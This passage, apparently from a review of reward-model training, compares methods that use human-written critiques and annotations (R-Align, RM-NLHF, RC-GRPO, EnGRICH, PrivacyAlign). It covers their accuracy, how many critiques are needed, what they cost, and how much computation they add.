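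The accuracy results fit this explanation. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.0%, compared with 88.1% for the label-only 14-billion-parameter model, and *R-Align* raised that model's score to 92.0%. On PPE-Preference, Gemini scores 62.7%, below the label-only model's 65.7%, and *R-Align* did not raise that model's score. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by either the cost of human annotation or the ability of the model that writes the references.

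In RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO, the other models mainly sort and match human reasons, so these methods depend more on what people wrote. In the test with 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini's agreement with the labels rose from 49% to 86% when it could compare the main arguments with a human critique. The sample is small, but it suggests that people's reasons gave GPT-5 mini information it could not reliably infer on its own.

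In *EnGRICH*, the contributions of the human critiques and the model are harder to separate. Qwen3.7-Max bases its rubrics on the critiques, but it also selects which remarks to include and words the rubric points itself. Comparing these rubrics with ones it writes for the same pairs without the critiques would show how much the human text adds.

### How many critiques are needed and what they cost

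*EnGRICH* compared 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 labels. Accuracy and critique quality improved with more critiques, with gains already at 3,000, or 5% of the pairs. The model that marks rubric points as matched, missing or incorrect improved very little, so the benefit came mainly from better rubrics.

Every additional human critique also came with a rubric and marked examples from Qwen3.7-Max, and with no human critiques, neither the rubric writer nor the critique checker had any supervised training. The gains therefore reflect both more human information and more help from a stronger model, so they don't isolate the value of human writing.

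Even 12,000 critiques take a lot of work, since the HelpSteer3 procedure requires at least 300 words of explanation per pair, or 3.6 million words in total. Wang and colleagues argue that much of this work is not extra, because asking for reasons also improves the labels by making annotators compare answers more carefully. On this view, developers who already collect reasons for quality control lose information by training only on the labels.

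Developers who would otherwise collect one-click labels have to weigh critiques against the many more labels the same budget could buy. The closest evidence is the new run of RC-GRPO, in which 12,000 pairs with critiques did about as well as 60,000 labels with Qwen3-4B and slightly worse with Gemma3-12B. If this held generally, critiques would be worth buying only when a pair with critiques costs less than about five labels. But the two sets of pairs came from different sources, so this ratio is at best a rough guide.

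Human critiques also reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them. Wang and colleagues warn that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not transfer well to data from regions or cultures with different preferences. If they don't, a MetaRM trained on one group's critiques would reward the wrong arguments on another group's pairs, even where the labels were correct.

The extra computation is modest by comparison. RM-NLHF increased the time per training step from 156 to 196 seconds (26%) for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 655 to 766 seconds (17%) for a 32-billion-parameter model. It limits the increase by comparing critiques while the model is still generating others. Doing one after the other would take 289 seconds for the smaller model and 874 for the larger. *EnGRICH* makes up to 32 comparisons between rubrics and critiques for each training pair, plus one more when a retry succeeds,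 and reports overhead similar to that of the two earlier methods. The finished reward model judges answers without the MetaRM or the rubrics, so this overhead applies only to training.

### Showing annotations to the judge

A reward model can also use human reasons without learning to predict or imitate them. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives the annotations to an untrained judge when it compares new answers to the same prompt.

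The dataset covers AI agents that write messages or take other actions for a user and may reveal private information. It contains 1,350 pairs of responses, with 3,516 annotations by 599 people. For each pair, annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better response, and explained their choice in writing.

Tamber and colleagues trained small policies with two kinds of reward. One came from a reward model trained to predict people's preferences and leak labels. The other came from an untrained judge, built from the same base model, that was given every annotation of the two original responses to the prompt. The table shows the share of each policy's responses to 200 test prompts that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

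| Policy | Before training | Trained reward model | Untrained judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge with annotations did better every time, although the gap for Qwen3-4B is within the uncertainty of a 200-prompt test. The annotations clearly mattered, because the same untrained models made the policies worse when used as judges without annotations.

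This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasons, because the trained reward model never learned from the omission labels. Policies trained with it left out important information in 59% to 62% of responses, compared with 49% to 52% for policies trained with the annotated judge. Leak rates were closer, and the trained reward model gave lower rates for two of the three policies. Much of the judge's advantage could therefore come from information about what people considered an omission, which a checkbox can record without a written explanation.

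The judge also had information about the specific prompt, while the trained reward model had to apply what it had learned from other prompts. The judge's method therefore works only for prompts that people have already annotated. During policy training, developers can reuse those annotations for any number of new responses to the same prompts, but a reward model that judges unfamiliar prompts must learn from the annotations in advance.
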